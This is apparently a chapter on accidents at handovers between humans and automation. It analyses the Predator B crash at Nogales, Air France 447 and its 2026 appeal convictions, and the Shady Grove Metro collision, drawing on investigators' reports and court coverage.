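A Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006 after its pilot, sitting in a ground station, deliberately moved control of the aircraft from one console to another and in doing so unknowingly shut off the fuel to its engine. Unlike on the A300 and the 737 MAX, the software did not oppose the pilot.

The Predator B is a remotely piloted turboprop with a 66-foot wingspan and a maximum weight of 10,000 pounds. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) owned the one that crashed and used it to watch the Mexican border. Under contract, its manufacturer, General Atomics, flew and maintained it from Libby Army Airfield in Sierra Vista, Arizona. The aircraft came down within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt. This was the first accident to an uncrewed aircraft that the NTSB formally investigated, according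 to *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Guzzetti and Schulze, 2008).

### One lever with two functions

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles side by side. The pilot normally flew from the left one, and a Border Patrol agent operated the aircraft's camera from the right one. If the left console failed, the pilot could fly from the right one, so both had the same levers. Each lever's function depended on whether its console was set to fly the aircraft or operate the camera.

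The condition lever caused the trouble at Nogales. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) gives its functions:

| Lever position | Console flying the aircraft | Console operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open, engine runs | Camera iris opens |
| Middle | Fuel valve closed, engine stops | Iris stays as it is |
| Back | Engine off, propeller blades turn edge-on to the wind | Iris closes |

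Camera operators usually left the lever on the right console in the middle position, which would stop the engine if the pilot started flying from that console.

The checklist for switching consoles required the pilot to turn on the stability system, set the ignition to "hot", and then match the condition, speed and power levers to those on the console that had been controlling the aircraft. It also called for a pilot in each seat, ready to switch back. CBP flew with one pilot at a time, so its procedure had an avionics technician take the second seat and help with the checklist.

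### The lock-up and the switch

Before take-off, the crew could not establish a radio link from the left console. The technician called the manufacturer, whose staff suggested swapping the main processor cards between the two consoles. The swap seemed to work, and the flight left almost two hours late. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to CBP, the NTSB later objected that such a swap might simply move the fault to the backup console.

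The accident pilot began his second turn at the controls at 03:00 local time. Soon afterwards, the lower screen on the left console went blank, then came back with its data frozen, which crews called a lock-up. The pilot phoned his instructor, who was in a hangar across the ramp. He told the Border Patrol agent that he needed the other seat, and the agent left the station. The technician twice advised the pilot to switch consoles.

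The pilot checked the stability system and the ignition on the right console, the first two items on the checklist. But he was working without the checklist and did not go on to match the levers. He told investigators he had been in a hurry. The technician did not take the second seat.

The ground station recorded what happened next, and radar and radio records cover the rest.

| Local time | Event |
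|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes from the left console to the right |
| 03:32:58 | Right console's condition lever is in the stop position |
| 03:33:01 | Engine-out warning appears on the right console |
| 03:33:15 | Ground station loses the camera picture |
| 03:33:48 | Speed warning appears; aircraft pitches up, then down |
| 03:34:11 | Aircraft enters a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | Ground station loses all data from the aircraft |
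| About 03:40 | Pilot tells air traffic control that he has lost the link |
| About 03:50 | Aircraft hits the ground |

### Why the pilot did not recognise an engine failure

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The upper display on a pilot's console shows engine data, which turn red when something is wrong. The right console's upper display was not showing these data because a camera operator does not need them. The engine-out warning appeared on a lower display within four seconds, but that display could highlight several warnings at once without ranking them by urgency.

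An alarm also sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault. The technician heard it and thought the aircraft had lost its satellite link. The aircraft did shut down its satellite equipment, but only because the engine had stopped and left the aircraft on battery power.

The pilot had just left one frozen console, and he concluded that the second had frozen too. The recorded data showed that this right-hand console was working normally. The mistake was easy to make because the system displayed no message when a console locked up, so crews had to infer it from screens that had gone blank or stopped updating. The NTSB concluded that if the pilot had quickly recognised the engine failure, he should have been able to restart the engine. The engine could not restart with the lever in the middle, so he would have had to move it forward.

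### What the lost-link program did

The Predator B had a lost-link program, a route stored on board before each flight. If the aircraft stopped receiving commands from the ground, it would fly this route by itself until the crew re-established contact. The pilot and the technician decided to trigger the program. The technician unplugged the left console's processor and switched off the ground station's radio terminal, which is probably why the data stop at 03:35:03. They expected the aircraft to climb to 15,000 feet and follow its route while they reconnected from a mobile control station nearby.

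With the engine running, the program first turned the aircraft to a preset heading and climbed at full power for 51 seconds if the aircraft was well below its programmed altitude. It then flew the aircraft to a point 2.5 nautical miles away and on to a series of further points. The aircraft could not land by itself, so if nobody restored the link, it would fly until it ran out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route.

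After the switch-off, the aircraft began to follow the program, but with its engine stopped it could only glide. The program could not open the fuel valve, and the automatic ignition system needed the satellite equipment, which was now off. The satellite link could in theory have given the crew limited control, but it had lost power for the same reason, and the right console's satellite control had been out of order since before the flight.

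Switching off the radio terminal therefore cut the only working link the crew could have used to restart the engine. The instructor reached the ground station soon after, looked at the levers and said they were in the wrong position. He tried to regain contact from both control stations, but the aircraft had already descended too low for a direct radio link.

The lost-link altitude was also wrong. The pilot who set up the mission had programmed it to 9,000 feet, and nobody increased it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one. Even with the engine running, the aircraft would not have done what the crew expected. The NTSB thought a higher setting would have improved the chance of reconnecting. With the engine stopped, a higher setting could only have slowed the descent, because the aircraft could not have held any altitude for long.

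The air traffic controllers responsible for the airspace did not know where the aircraft was going either, and they did not know its location for nearly three hours. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the FAA, the aircraft's transponder, which sends its identity and altitude to radar, lost power at about 03:33. The controllers expected the aircraft to return to Libby, as it had in earlier lost-link events, but CBP had changed the programmed route without telling them. Neither the pilot nor the controllers declared an emergency, and a supervisor waited about 45 minutes to hear that the aircraft had landed.

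### A clear transfer that still failed

Unlike the unnoticed transfer at San Francisco, this one was deliberate. The pilot told the person in the other seat and made the transfer at a time known to the second from the recording. A spoken exchange of control prevents misunderstandings between two people, but the same pilot was flying before and after, so there was no such misunderstanding to prevent.

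The transfer failed because the receiving console's controls did not match the state of the aircraft. The console's lever sends a command continuously, even when no one is touching it. The aircraft was flying with its fuel valve open when it began following commands from a console whose lever was set to closed. In an airliner, both pilots use the same thrust levers, so the engine setting stays the same when one pilot hands over to the other. With two separate sets of levers, a person or an automatic system has to match their positions before the transfer.

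Carrigan, Long and colleagues, in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, classify the error as mode confusion, but the term fits only loosely. The pilot knew the right console had changed from operating the camera to flying the aircraft, because he had switched it deliberately. He overlooked the effect of the change on a lever already set for the camera. A clearer display of the console's mode would not have helped him much, but a display comparing the lever's position with the fuel valve's might have.

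The crew's later decision to rely on the lost-link program was just as deliberate. That transfer of control also failed, because the program could steer the aircraft but could not reverse the command that was bringing it down.

### What would have caught the mismatch

Matching the levers takes only a few seconds and would have prevented the accident, but it relies on a pilot remembering to do it when a screen has just frozen. The procedure's requirement for a second person partly guarded against forgetting, as long as that person read the checklist aloud or looked at the levers.

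An interlock would block the transfer of control while the two consoles' levers were in different positions, so matching them would not depend on memory. Carrigan and colleagues recommend one, together with a warning to the pilot. The NTSB knew of a similar proposed design change after the accident, but in October 2007 it still could not judge whether the change worked because CBP and General Atomics had not released the details. Pilots switch consoles mainly when one of them has failed, so an interlock that needs a lever reading from the frozen console could block the transfer just when the pilot needs it. Comparing the levers on the new console with the aircraft's actual state would be safer.

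A distinctive engine-out alarm would have come after the mistake but still in time to help. The first warning appeared about two minutes before the ground station lost contact, much longer than the seconds available at San Francisco, and the remedy was to move one lever.

The NTSB made 22 recommendations, 17 to CBP and five to the FAA. It asked CBP to have General Atomics modify the system so that inadvertent engine shutdowns could not occur, without prescribing an interlock, and to provide distinct warnings ranked by urgency. Other recommendations to CBP dealt with what happens after a shutdown:

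- Keep the transponder and other essential equipment powered if the engine stops.
- Provide a way to restart the engine during a lost-link flight without a direct radio link.
- Plan lost-link routes to limit the danger to people below, with a safe area for a crash landing.
- Train pilots in what the aircraft will do when it loses the link.

The Board also wanted a backup pilot, or someone who could provide equivalent safety, readily available on every flight. At a July 2010 hearing, the head of CBP's air operations said that both seats now had FAA-certified pilots (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2011). This addressed the staffing problem, but the testimony does not show whether the consoles had changed.

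### Pilot error, design and oversight

FlightGlobal reported in 2006 that "operator error" had caused the crash, citing preliminary information from the NTSB. The NTSB's final finding of probable cause began with the pilot's failure to use the checklist, but it also included the absence of a flight instructor from the ground station. The Board listed the unresolved lock-ups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and CBP's inadequate supervision of the programme as contributing factors.

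The pilot should not have been flying without that instructor. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which has no condition lever to match, but only 27 on the Predator B. He had missed five training events, including both the ground and the in-flight events on handing over control. The Air Force representative who normally approved such pilots had not yet approved him. General Atomics instead got verbal approval from a CBP employee who was still training for that role, on condition that an instructor was physically present. The instructor diagnosed the problem quickly when he arrived, which is good evidence that his absence mattered.

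The lock-ups had also become routine. A log recorded 16 of them in the four and a half months before the crash, and crews generally dealt with them by turning the power off and on. Guzzetti and Schulze ask why anyone tolerated failures that nobody would accept in the cockpit of a crewed aircraft. Part of the reason is that the FAA had little authority over government flights of this kind, so CBP had to regulate its own operation, and it lacked the engineering and maintenance expertise to oversee its contractor properly.

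Carrigan and colleagues argue that the NTSB concentrated on the operators' errors and missed organisational causes. This is unfair to the Board's letter to CBP, which covers training, maintenance and oversight at length. The criticism is stronger if limited to the probable cause statement, which does not mention the design of the lever. Yet in the same letter the Board wrote that giving one lever two functions can create an unsafe condition, and cited a case from July 2004, when the engine of a Coast Guard Altair, a very similar General Atomics aircraft, stopped after the crew switched operating positions and cut off the fuel. That crew restarted the engine.

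The pilot skipped a written step that would have saved the aircraft, so the finding against him is correct but incomplete. The right console's lever was usually set in a position that would stop the engine whenever control passed to it, unless somebody intervened, and the same hazard had appeared on a nearly identical aircraft 21 months earlier. Better training would have made the omission less likely, but only a design change could have stopped one forgotten step from shutting down the engine.

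## Air France 447: the autopilot hands back the aircraft

The autopilot on Air France Flight 447 disconnected by itself, at night over the Atlantic, because the aircraft's speed measurements no longer agreed. At Nogales, the pilot had chosen when control would pass. Flight 447's engines were working normally and the aircraft was flying level at 35,000 feet when the autopilot disconnected. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, on 1 June 2009, and all 228 people on board died.

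The aircraft was an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with three pilots. Most of what is known about its last minutes comes from the BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Searchers took almost two years to find the wreckage, at a depth of 3,900 metres, and investigators could not read the flight recorders until May 2011.

The captain went to rest at about 2:02 UTC, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one in the right seat was flying and standing in for the captain, although he had 807 hours on this type of aircraft and his colleague in the left seat had 4,479.

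### Two layers of automation

An A330 pilot flies with a sidestick, a short joystick beside the seat. It sends electrical signals to five computers, which work out how far to move each control surface. Airbus calls each set of rules for doing this a control law, and the aircraft has several.

Under normal law, pulling the stick back commands a load factor rather than an elevator position. The load factor determines how sharply the flight path curves upwards. If the pilot lets go, the computers hold the aircraft on its path and trim the stabilizer accordingly. They also enforce limits on bank, nose attitude, load factor, speed and angle of attack. While the angle-of-attack limit is working, the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

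The autopilot and autothrust run on two other computers, which steer the aircraft along its route and set engine power. These computers also drive the flight director's steering crossbars on each pilot's main display. If a pilot switches the autopilot off, normal law and its limits remain. On Flight 447 the crew lost the autopilot and the stall protection together, because both depended on airspeed readings.

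### How ice removed both

The A330 measures airspeed with three Pitot probes, heated tubes that face the oncoming air and sense its pressure. In some high-altitude clouds, ice crystals enter a tube faster than the heater can clear them. The measured pressure drops, and so does the indicated speed, generally for a minute or two.

The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one speed strays too far from the other two, they discard it and average the rest. If those two then disagree, the computers reject both, because either could be wrong, and change to a control law called alternate 2. A fall of more than 30 knots in one second has the same effect. The autopilot's computers make a similar check, and they disconnect the autopilot and autothrust when fewer than two sources of air data are valid.

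Under Alternate 2, pushing or pulling the stick still commanded a load factor, but moving it sideways now directly controlled the surfaces that roll the aircraft. The angle-of-attack limit was gone. The aircraft still had a stall warning, a voice repeating "stall" followed by a cricket sound, but the pilots had to act on it themselves.

The ice also affected the altitude reading, which the aircraft corrects for speed. When the indicated speed fell sharply, the main altimeters would have shown a false drop of about 300 feet. This may be part of why the pilot flying pulled back on the stick.

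### From the disconnection to the sea

Four minutes before the disconnection, the pilot flying had warned the cabin crew to expect turbulence. The copilots had then turned slightly left, probably to avoid weather on the radar, and slowed a little. The nose was about 2.5° above the horizon.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Altitude | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot and autothrust disconnect; pilot flying pulls back | 35,000 ft | Sounds briefly, twice |
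| 2:10:16 | Pilot in left seat says "we've lost the speeds"; nose rises to 11° | Climbing | Silent |
| 2:10:36 | Left speed display recovers, at 223 knots | About 37,000 ft | Silent |
| 2:10:51 | Pilot flying applies full thrust and pulls back again | Still climbing | Starts, and continues |
| About 2:11:06 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots; nose soon reaches 16° | Peaks at about 38,000 ft | Sounding |
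| 2:11:37 | Pilot in left seat takes control; pilot flying takes it back | Falling | Sounding |
| 2:11:42 | Captain returns; speed readings become invalid | About 35,000 ft | Stops after 54 seconds |
| About 2:12:17 | Pilot flying pushes forward | Falling | Restarts |

By 2:10:36 the first climb had slowed the aircraft by about 50 knots and used up its margin. The pilot in the left seat had noticed the climb and asked the pilot flying several times to descend, and the nose came down to a little over 6°. At 2:10:49 the angle of attack was just under 5° and the aircraft was still flying normally. Two seconds later the stall warning began, and the pilot flying pulled back again.

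Over the next minute the computers followed his stick commands and trimmed the stabilizer from 3° to 13° nose-up, where it stayed until the end of the flight. At Nagoya the autopilot had moved the stabilizer against the pilot, but here the trim and the pilot were working in the same direction, so no opposing force alerted him.

At 2:13:32 the pilot flying said that they were about to reach 10,000 feet. The ground proximity alarm sounded at 2:14:17. When the recording stopped 11 seconds later, the nose was 16° above the horizon and the aircraft was falling at almost 11,000 feet a minute.

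### What the crew could tell about the change

When the autopilot disconnects, the crew hears an alarm like a cavalry charge and sees a red message and a warning light. The pilot flying said "I have the controls" straight away. The alarm was not a takeover request, because the autopilot had already disconnected when it sounded. The humans now had control, both in the software's logic and in both pilots' understanding.

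It was less clear how the aircraft they controlled would behave. The pilot in the left seat read out "alternate law protections" from the ECAM, the central screen that lists faults, and mentioned the change of law again as he went through the messages. The wording was correct, but a pilot had to remember that it meant the aircraft would now stall if someone held the stick back. Few airline pilots ever fly an Airbus outside normal law except in a simulator.

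The computers had rejected the speed readings because they disagreed with each other, but the ECAM listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the locked engine thrust. The left-seat pilot worked out the cause from the speed displays within 11 seconds. He then read out the messages in a disorganised way, and neither copilot connected the loss of speeds with the procedure for it. That procedure has the crew hold a known nose attitude and engine power, which keep the aircraft at a safe speed even if no instrument shows it.

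Meanwhile the flight director's crossbars kept disappearing and reappearing. The crew had not switched them off, so they came back whenever two sets of air data were valid again, in a mode that holds the current heading and vertical speed. If the aircraft was climbing then, the bars would guide the pilot to keep climbing. The BEA thought they might have led him to believe that his inputs were right. Air France's manual told crews to turn the bars off if they were not going to follow them.

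### A stall warning that stopped in a stall

The stall warning depended on the angle of attack, which three vanes measured but no display showed. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the margin before the warning is only about 1.5°, so a brisk pull on the sidestick can trigger it. This explains the two short warnings at the start. They were genuine, but a pilot could easily dismiss them as false because they were so brief and came amid so many other alarms.

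It is harder to explain why the crew never diagnosed the stall after the continuous warning began at 2:10:51. The warning sounded for 54 seconds, accompanied by vibration that the cockpit microphone picked up. The BEA considered several explanations, including that the pilots had heard the warning too rarely in training to recognise it. They may also have confused the stall with flying too fast, which many pilots regard as a serious danger at high altitude and associate with similar vibration.

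Then the stall warning stopped, although the angle of attack had passed 40°. The aircraft was falling so steeply, with its nose so high, that all three measured speeds had dropped below 60 knots. Below that speed, the computers treat readings from the angle-of-attack vanes as invalid, because the vanes need enough airflow to line up properly. Without this rule, the warning could sound for no reason.

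Half a minute later, the pilot flying correctly pushed forward. The angle of attack decreased, the measured speeds became valid, and the stall warning came back. To anyone in the cockpit, lowering the nose would have seemed to cause the warning. This is a plausible reason why nobody kept the nose down afterwards, and it misled the captain most, since he walked in just as the warning stopped. The misleading warning cannot explain how the aircraft stalled, because the crew had already gone almost a minute without responding to a steady warning.

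### Two sidesticks

The control columns in a Boeing 777, and in the older A300, are linked, so when one pilot pulls, the other column moves too. The A330's sidesticks move independently. If both pilots move their sticks at once, the computers add the two signals, up to the limit of one stick at full travel. If one pilot pulls halfway back while the other pushes halfway forward, the signals cancel out.

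To prevent this, each stick has a priority button. Holding it down disconnects the other stick, and if both pilots press, the last to press gets control. Holding the button for about 40 seconds locks the other stick out until someone presses a button again. Lights in front of the pilots and a recorded voice indicate who has priority, and most of these aircraft also play a "dual input" call when both sticks are in use. Pilots are also supposed to say aloud who is flying.

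At 2:11:37 the pilot in the left seat said "controls to the left" and took priority. His colleague took priority back almost immediately without saying anything. If the pilot in the left seat missed the lights and the voice while the stall warning was sounding, he would have found the change hard to notice. The aircraft was barely responding to either pilot by then, so a disconnected stick would have felt much like a connected one.

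At about 2:13:47, about 40 seconds before the crash, both pilots moved their sticks at the same time, and the pilot flying said "go ahead you have the controls".

The left-seat pilot had to infer his colleague's inputs mainly from the nose attitude, altitude and rate of climb. Early on, these were enough for him to tell that the aircraft was climbing, and he said so. He could not feel the other stick, and it was hard to see on the far side of his colleague in a dim cockpit. Once the aircraft had stalled, the instruments showed a raised nose and a rapid descent, and he could not tell from these whether the pilot flying was pulling, pushing or doing nothing. He was also correcting someone who was formally standing in for the captain, although he was the more experienced of the two.

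### Surprise and training

To understand the pilots' behaviour, the BEA set up a human factors group with a specialist in cognitive science, a doctor and pilots. According to the BEA's account, the disconnection surprised the crew, and the pilot flying made inputs that were too large for high altitude. He moved the stick sideways almost from stop to stop to control the roll, which alternate 2 had made more sensitive, and also raised the nose. The copilots then lost their shared understanding of the situation and never regained it. This fits the laboratory findings on people who take over abruptly from automation, except that the pilot's first response was too fast, rather than too slow as in the laboratory.

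Neither copilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-speed procedure at high altitude. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable speed during the previous training season, but it did not reproduce a failure in cruise. Their A330 training covered only the differences from types they already flew, so for stalls the copilots relied on sessions from their A320 courses, in 1998 and 2004. Only the captain had trained for high-altitude flight. He had studied flight at 35,000 feet in a simulator in 1997 and practised a stall at 33,000 feet during his A300 training in 1990. He was out of the cockpit for the minute and a half in which the aircraft stalled.

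When the stall warning sounded, the pilot flying applied full thrust and kept the nose up. This looks like a response for low altitude, where the ground is close and engines have ample thrust in reserve. At 38,000 feet the engines had little thrust in reserve, and only lowering the nose could end the stall.

### Would linked controls have saved the aircraft?

Critics of the sidestick argue that a linked column would have moved back towards the left-seat pilot whenever his colleague pulled, so he would have seen and felt the mistake. The captain, standing behind them, could have seen it too. There was still time to act on this. Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the court's list of the faults it found in the case, cites experts who thought the aircraft recoverable at 35,000 feet, about its altitude when the captain entered the cockpit.

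Defenders of unlinked sticks can point to crews who had linked columns and still stalled. In December 1974, ice blocked the Pitot probes of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 climbing out of New York. The crew believed the falsely high speed readings, raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, and died in the crash. At Nagoya, the captain had a linked column but did not realise how hard his first officer was pushing. Unlinked sticks also have the advantage that one can jam without blocking the other.

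Linked sidesticks would probably not have prevented Flight 447's first climb, because the left-seat pilot noticed the climb anyway and asked for a descent. They could have made more difference after 2:10:51, when the pilots could no longer infer the stick position from the instruments. But seeing a colleague pull back helps only a pilot who knows that pulling is wrong, and nobody in the cockpit had recognised the stall. Linked controls no longer require a column, as some newer business jets have sidesticks with motors that make each one copy the other's movements.

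How much responsibility the crew bore is a separate argument. The BEA's list of causes starts with the inconsistent speeds, but the other five all concern what the pilots did or failed to do. Flying's *The Final Chapter* describes almost all the events in the report as matters of crew training and expectations. Airbus has consistently blamed the pilots' actions. DW's *France* reports that Pascal Weil, a former test pilot representing Air France, said at the first trial that the reasons for the crew's reaction remained largely "a mystery". *Crash du Rio-Paris : la justice annule un rapport d'experts* (Trevidic, 2015) describes how Air France persuaded a court to annul an expert report, commissioned at Airbus's request, that blamed an inappropriate reaction by the crew. The court annulled it because of a procedural error, so the ruling doesn't show whether the experts were right.

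The pilot's inputs are difficult to defend, because the aircraft would have kept flying if he had held the nose and thrust roughly where they were. Air France crews had also met the same icing repeatedly in 2008 and 2009 without crashing. Those incidents weaken the claim that no crew could have handled the failure, but they also gave Air France and Airbus a warning that became central to the criminal case.

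### Acquittal, then conviction

According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), French investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019, but appeal judges reversed the dismissal in May 2021 and sent Airbus and Air France to trial for involuntary manslaughter. The trial court acquitted both on 17 April 2023. Prosecutors appealed ten days later, and a second trial ran from September to November 2025.

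The 2023 court found carelessness and negligence, and held the companies liable under civil law. Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026) reports that it acquitted them because it found no certain causal link with the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Court of Appeal found that link, convicted both companies and fined each the maximum of €225,000.

The judges found four faults by Airbus:

- Its ECAM did not show a message explaining the origin of the failure in the first seconds.
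- It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It classified the loss of speed measurements as "Major" rather than "Hazardous". The higher category would have allowed regulators to order changes to training or ground the aircraft.
- It was slow to tell airlines what it knew about ice crystals and Pitot probes.

Air France trained its crews inadequately for the situation and made poor use of the reports they had filed on earlier icing incidents. In the judgment's words, each fault contributed to the deaths in an "indirect, but certain" way.

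The two courts differed mainly over the pilots. Airbus argued that the pilots' mistakes were the real cause of the crash and broke any causal link to its own faults. The appeal judges replied that the pilots' actions were part of that link, because the companies had left them unprepared for an extremely complex failure. The judges accepted that the pilots might have made errors, but the presiding judge said that they had tried everything and that "nothing" could be held against them. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* quotes the ruling as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The pilots' union SNPL (2026) welcomed the decision.

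Of these faults, the training fault has the clearest link to the crash, because the copilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had never practised. A stall recovery procedure would have helped only if the crew had recognised the stall. The missing ECAM message has a weaker link still, because the left-seat pilot had already announced the loss of the speeds. The message would have helped by directing the copilots to the right procedure before they became absorbed in the other alarms.

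The BEA had asked only what led to the crash and what would make another less likely, and it issued 41 safety recommendations. Emirates 24/7's *Corporate manslaughter?* (2026) notes that, for a conviction, prosecutors had to prove that each company had been negligent and that its negligence had helped cause the deaths. An input can therefore be "inappropriate" in the safety report without excusing the manufacturer in court. The companies could be guilty even if the pilots had also made serious mistakes, so the statement that nothing could be held against the pilots goes further than a conviction required.

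Airbus objects in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' position at the first trial. The prosecutors had changed their position by the second trial and asked for convictions despite the pilots' errors, according to Zougmore's *Crash du Rio-Paris : Air France et Airbus condamnés en appel* (2026).

Both companies announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court (Dagouret, 2026, *Vol AF447 : Airbus et Air France condamnés en appel pour homicides involontaires*). As of October 2026, no hearing date or ruling had appeared, so the convictions were not final. The court examines whether the lower court applied the law correctly and does not rehear the evidence. It can uphold the judgment or annul it, with or without sending the case back for another trial.

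## Shady Grove 1996: a train operator refused permission to drive manually

On the evening of 6 January 1996, a Washington Metro train ran through Shady Grove, the last station on the Red Line, and hit a parked train. The operator died, and the two passengers were unhurt. The train was still under automatic control when it crashed, unlike Air France 447, whose pilots had to fly manually after the autopilot disconnected. The operator had told the control centre that the train was going unusually fast, and a controller had told him to stay in automatic.

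### How the automation set a train's speed

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996) describes three modes for Metro's trains. In mode 1 (grade 2 automation), software drove the train while the operator watched. In mode 2, the operator drove with automatic train protection still on. Mode 3 had no speed protection and was for equipment failures.

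Two speed limits applied in mode 1. The protection system sent each train a maximum speed for the section of track it was on. The control centre could set a lower limit by choosing one of eight performance levels. Between Rockville and Shady Grove, level 1 allowed the full 75 mph, level 3 allowed 59 and level 4 allowed 49. The operator's console displayed both limits and the train's actual speed.

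A train received its performance level only at a station. If it stopped with its front car beyond the platform, it lost the level when the doors opened and could not pick it up again. It then left at the highest speed the protection system allowed. The NTSB objected that a safe design would have imposed the lowest speed when the command was missing.

To stop at a station, a train detected markers between the rails, the first usually 2,700 feet before the middle of the platform, and slowed in steps. The system could command the brakes but could not check whether the train was slowing as fast as it should.

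The track sections were laid out for trains that could always slow by at least 1.65 mph per second. But Metro's cars had an anti-slide system that eased the brakes when the wheels began to slide, and its specification required a car to slow by only 0.88 mph per second on very slippery rails. A car could therefore meet the specification and still be unable to stop in the distance available. This mismatch had probably existed for most of Metro's 20 years, but operators had driven manually in bad weather, so stopping in time had depended on their judgment.

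### The order against manual driving

Metro's rulebook required manual driving in bad weather, with trains entering stations at no more than 25 mph. Operators also drove manually one day a week to keep in practice, and on the first trip each morning in case there was moisture or tools on the track. Metro ended all three practices in November 1995.

Metro stopped manual driving because of damage to wheels. A wheel that locks and slides along the rail wears a flat spot, and Metro recorded 77 such incidents in four wet days that month. Its vehicle engineers blamed manual braking and recommended less manual driving in winter storms. The director of engineering wanted more tests first and did not pass the recommendation on. Senior managers stopped manual driving anyway, on the same day that engineers began preparing tests to find the cause.

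The order was a notice to control centre staff, dated 17 November. It barred controllers from permitting manual driving "except in an emergency situation" but did not define an emergency. The control centre's superintendent wrote it on guidance from the general superintendent for rail transportation. The deputy general manager for operations had apparently made the decision. A controller could make an exception by declaring an emergency. Otherwise, only the deputy general manager or another executive could reconsider the policy.

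Train operators never received this notice. A memorandum of 20 November restated the existing rule that they needed the control centre's authorization to change from automatic to manual, but omitted that controllers now had orders to refuse.

Station overruns increased immediately after the order. Metro had 14 in the first 17 days of November and 49 in the remaining 13, although less than half as much rain and snow fell in the second period. There were 85 in December. Flattened wheels also increased slightly, from 82 in the six weeks before the order to 92 in the six weeks after it. Other factors may have contributed to both increases, but the NTSB found no sign that managers had examined either. Managers regarded overruns as an inconvenience to passengers.

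### The evening of 6 January

Snow began in the Washington area shortly after 9 p.m., and after 10 p.m. operators started reporting overruns. Two controllers were handling the Red Line, one on the radio and the other setting signals and performance levels. The second controller said he asked the superintendent several times between 10:00 and 10:30 to let operators drive manually, and the superintendent refused each time. The superintendent did not recall being asked, but told investigators he would have refused because of his instructions. Investigators recorded no request to the general superintendent, who was on a floor above in a command centre for the storm.

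The operator of train T-111 had qualified ten weeks earlier. He had no trouble at his first 21 stops.

| Time | Event | Actual speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10:27:35 | Operator reports overrunning Twinbrook by all four cars; controller tells him to continue in automatic | – |
| 10:31:55 | Operator reports overrunning Rockville by one car; controller tells him to open the doors of the other three | – |
| 10:35:30 | Operator reports that both speed limits read 75 mph; controller tells him to stay in automatic | About 45 mph |
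| 10:36:40 | Operator reports "75/75/75" | 75 mph |
| 10:37:05 | Controller asks whether the speed has dropped; operator answers "35/35" | Over 50 mph |
| Soon after | Train passes its stopping point at Shady Grove | 36 mph |
| Soon after | Train hits the parked train | 22–29 mph |

The train should have received a limit of 59 mph at Rockville, but it did not because its front car was past the end of the platform. The controller understood this and explained it to the operator over the radio, but he could not send a new limit because the next place the train could receive one was Shady Grove.

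The answer "35/35" misled the controller because it matched the two speed limits on the console at that point, while the train was going much faster. He said afterwards that he felt the system was slowing the train as it should. When he got this answer, the train was about 1,140 feet from the platform and, at those speeds, had roughly half a minute left.

T-111 had begun braking at about 73 mph, 2,822 feet before its stopping point and 3,422 feet before the parked train. On the icy rails it slowed by only about 1.1 mph per second, two-thirds of the rate the track was designed for. At that rate a train needs about 3,750 feet to stop from 75 mph but only about 2,300 feet from 59 mph, because stopping distance increases with the square of the speed. If T-111 had been held to its proper limit of 59 mph, it might still have overrun the platform, but it would probably have stopped short of the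 parked train.

The parked train was a spare, kept ready to replace one that broke down. Supervisors had given spoken instructions to keep such trains off the arrival track, but staff at Shady Grove routinely ignored them.

### What the operator could do and what he was allowed to do

The operator knew the software was driving, and the controller confirmed it by radio about two minutes before the collision, so this was not mode confusion. A clearer display of the mode would not have given the operator any new information. Neither man knew that the train could no longer stop in the distance it had.

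From the cab, the operator could switch to manual, stop the train through the automatic system, or press the emergency brake button. He could not slow the train while staying in automatic. He needed permission to switch to manual but not to stop, because rule 3.1 of Metro's handbook told operators to stop if anyone, of any rank, gave an instruction that endangered passengers. But to stop under that rule, he had to decide that the control centre was wrong. He had probably never driven faster than about 60 mph or in such weather, and the controller had given no hint of danger.

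The controller told investigators that he did not think he had an emergency in which he could overrule the policy and "put my job on the line". He and the superintendent had each asked before whether to stop a train running at 75 mph, and each was told to let it continue. Yet a board in the control centre still listed 59 mph as the limit for the whole system, and the operator's instructor said she had taught the operator never to exceed it. After the accident, the deputy general manager said that accepting 75 mph as normal was "a bad decision".

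Later accounts often simplify the refusal. *Human-Factors and Automation-Related Accidents in the Railway Industry* (Ahmadi Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues, 2021) says that the operator of the crashed train asked to turn off the automatic speed control and was refused. The NTSB recorded requests only from the controller, who asked about trains in general before T-111 left Rockville. The order did harm partly by discouraging people from asking, and nobody asked for permission when T-111 reported 75 mph, the most dangerous moment of the evening.

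Manual control would not have improved the train's brakes, so it would have helped only if the operator had used it to go slower or brake earlier, as the old 25 mph rule required. When investigators tested an identical train on wetted rails, an operator braking hard needed 3,529 feet to stop from 74 mph, which was still too far, but only 1,492 feet from 57 mph. For a new operator in his first snowstorm, the safest course would have been to stop the train and then continue at low speed.

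### Findings and Metro's response

The NTSB placed the probable cause entirely with Metro's management and board of directors. They had made automatic operation standard in all weather without understanding its limits, had not let control centre staff use their own judgment, and had not enforced the ban on parking spare trains on the arrival track. The NTSB's findings on San Francisco and Nogales began with the crew, but here it concluded that the operator had acted in line with his limited experience, and that controllers were responsible for the trains without having the authority they needed.

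The Board thought the controllers should have recognised the danger. They knew that the rails were slippery, that T-111 had overrun two stations and that it was now going much faster, and a train stood on the track ahead. The emergency exception gave them some room to act, but their superiors had already told them that 75 mph was not an emergency, so it is reasonable to trace their inaction to the policy.

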